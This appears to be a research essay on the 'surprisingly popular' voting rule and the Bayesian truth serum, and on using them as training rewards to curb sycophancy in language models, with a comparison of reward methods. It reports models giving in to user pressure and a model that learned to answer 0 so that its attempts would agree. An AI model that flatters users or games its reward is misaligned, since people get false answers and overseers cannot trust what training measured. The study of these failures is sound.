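*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method that uses people's expectations to find the truth, whereas the other methods try to remove the effect of those expectations. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that is more common than people predicted.

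The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, because they know that Philadelphia is a large and historic city, and they expect almost everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect to be outnumbered because they can see why others would get it wrong. Both groups therefore predict many yes votes, and fewer people say yes than predicted.

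The same thing could happen with the cake pans. (These numbers are invented.)

| Respondents | Share | Predicted share of "same size" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "same size" | 60% | 80% |
| Answer "different sizes" | 40% | 70% |

On average, people predict that 76% will answer "same size" (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 70), but only 60% do. They predict 24% for "different sizes", but 40% choose it. That makes it surprisingly popular, so the rule selects it even though it lost the vote.

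Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule finds the best answer that the available evidence supports, if there are enough respondents and they reason ideally. In their tests on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that the votes would divide fairly evenly.

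The rule depends on a minority who know the truth and on predictions that reflect how common the mistake is. If the average prediction for "same size" had been 55%, the 60% vote would have made the falsehood surprisingly popular. Respondents could also manipulate the rule by predicting dishonestly low support for an answer they want to win.

A scoring system called the Bayesian truth serum discourages such manipulation by rewarding people for accurate predictions and for giving answers that are more common than predicted. An answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. With the pan figures, "different sizes" would score about ln(0.40/0.24) = 0.51 and "same size" about ln(0.60/0.76) = −0.24.

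Mytsyk and colleagues used this score to train a language model. The model answered each true-or-false question several times while a user pressed it to accept an opinion, and with each answer it predicted how its other attempts would turn out. After training, it changed its answer under pressure 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The reward worked as well as one for being correct, even though it didn't use correct answers or human ratings.

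It is not clear why this worked. The benefit disappeared when the researchers stopped rewarding accurate predictions, but a related scoring system that uses no predictions also reduced sycophancy. The researchers conjecture that the benefit comes from giving rarer answers a higher reward. All the respondents were copies of one model, so this training could help the model stand by its existing beliefs but could not correct a mistake that all the copies shared.

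Rewarding a model only for agreement among its answers can fail badly. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small model trained this way correctly calculated the mass of sugar for a solution as 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It had learned to answer 0 to unrelated questions too, because its attempts then always matched. The truth serum gives no reward for popularity when everyone gives an answer and everyone predicts it.

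Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used a related method that rewards an answer for helping another model predict what other models will say. Training with this method restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost when it was fine-tuned to deceive, even when the predicting model was about sixty times smaller.

The surprisingly popular rule may not help when combining answers from different AI models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that, under its assumptions, the rule is no better than a majority vote among language models. The paper suggests that capable models have fewer of the shared biases that the rule corrects in people. The rule seems more promising for human raters, who do share misconceptions. However, nobody appears to have trained an assistant on human preferences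 corrected this way, and every rater would have to predict other raters' choices as well as make their own.

### Rewards that a program can check

Developers already use automatically checked rewards in training, and these rewards need no rater. Code is run against tests, and a proof checker accepts a valid proof however surprising the theorem is. Most of the other methods have been tested much less.

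| Method | What it needs | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Models that can argue both sides | Human verdicts, without training |
| Separate prompt writers and raters | Raters who don't share the user's mistake | Conjecture only |
| Balance valid and invalid claims | Knowledge of which claims are valid | Training on artificial examples |
| Agreement penalty | Detectors for agreement and false beliefs | Selection among finished answers |
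| Model of the rater's beliefs | Knowledge of the facts and the beliefs | Theory only |
| Surprisingly popular rule | Predictions of other people's answers | Human votes, without training; related rewards in training, without people |
| Tests and proofs | A task that a program can check | Routine training |

Automatic checks can still contain someone's false belief. Chandra and colleagues' problems had numerical answers that a program could compare with a key, but experts had written the key. Training with the original key would have penalized the model for answers that later proved correct. Chandra and colleagues also found two problems that didn't fully specify their conventions, so more than one answer was acceptable. A proof checker doesn't need an answer key, but somebody still has to state the right theorem, and a program can pass every test while failing in a case nobody thought to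 include.

Many questions also have no such check. Chandra and colleagues point out that even in physics, checkable calculations come late in the work, after someone has decided which questions are worth asking. Those decisions depend on human judgment, and an assistant that learns from people's reactions to its suggestions may learn to propose what they already find interesting.
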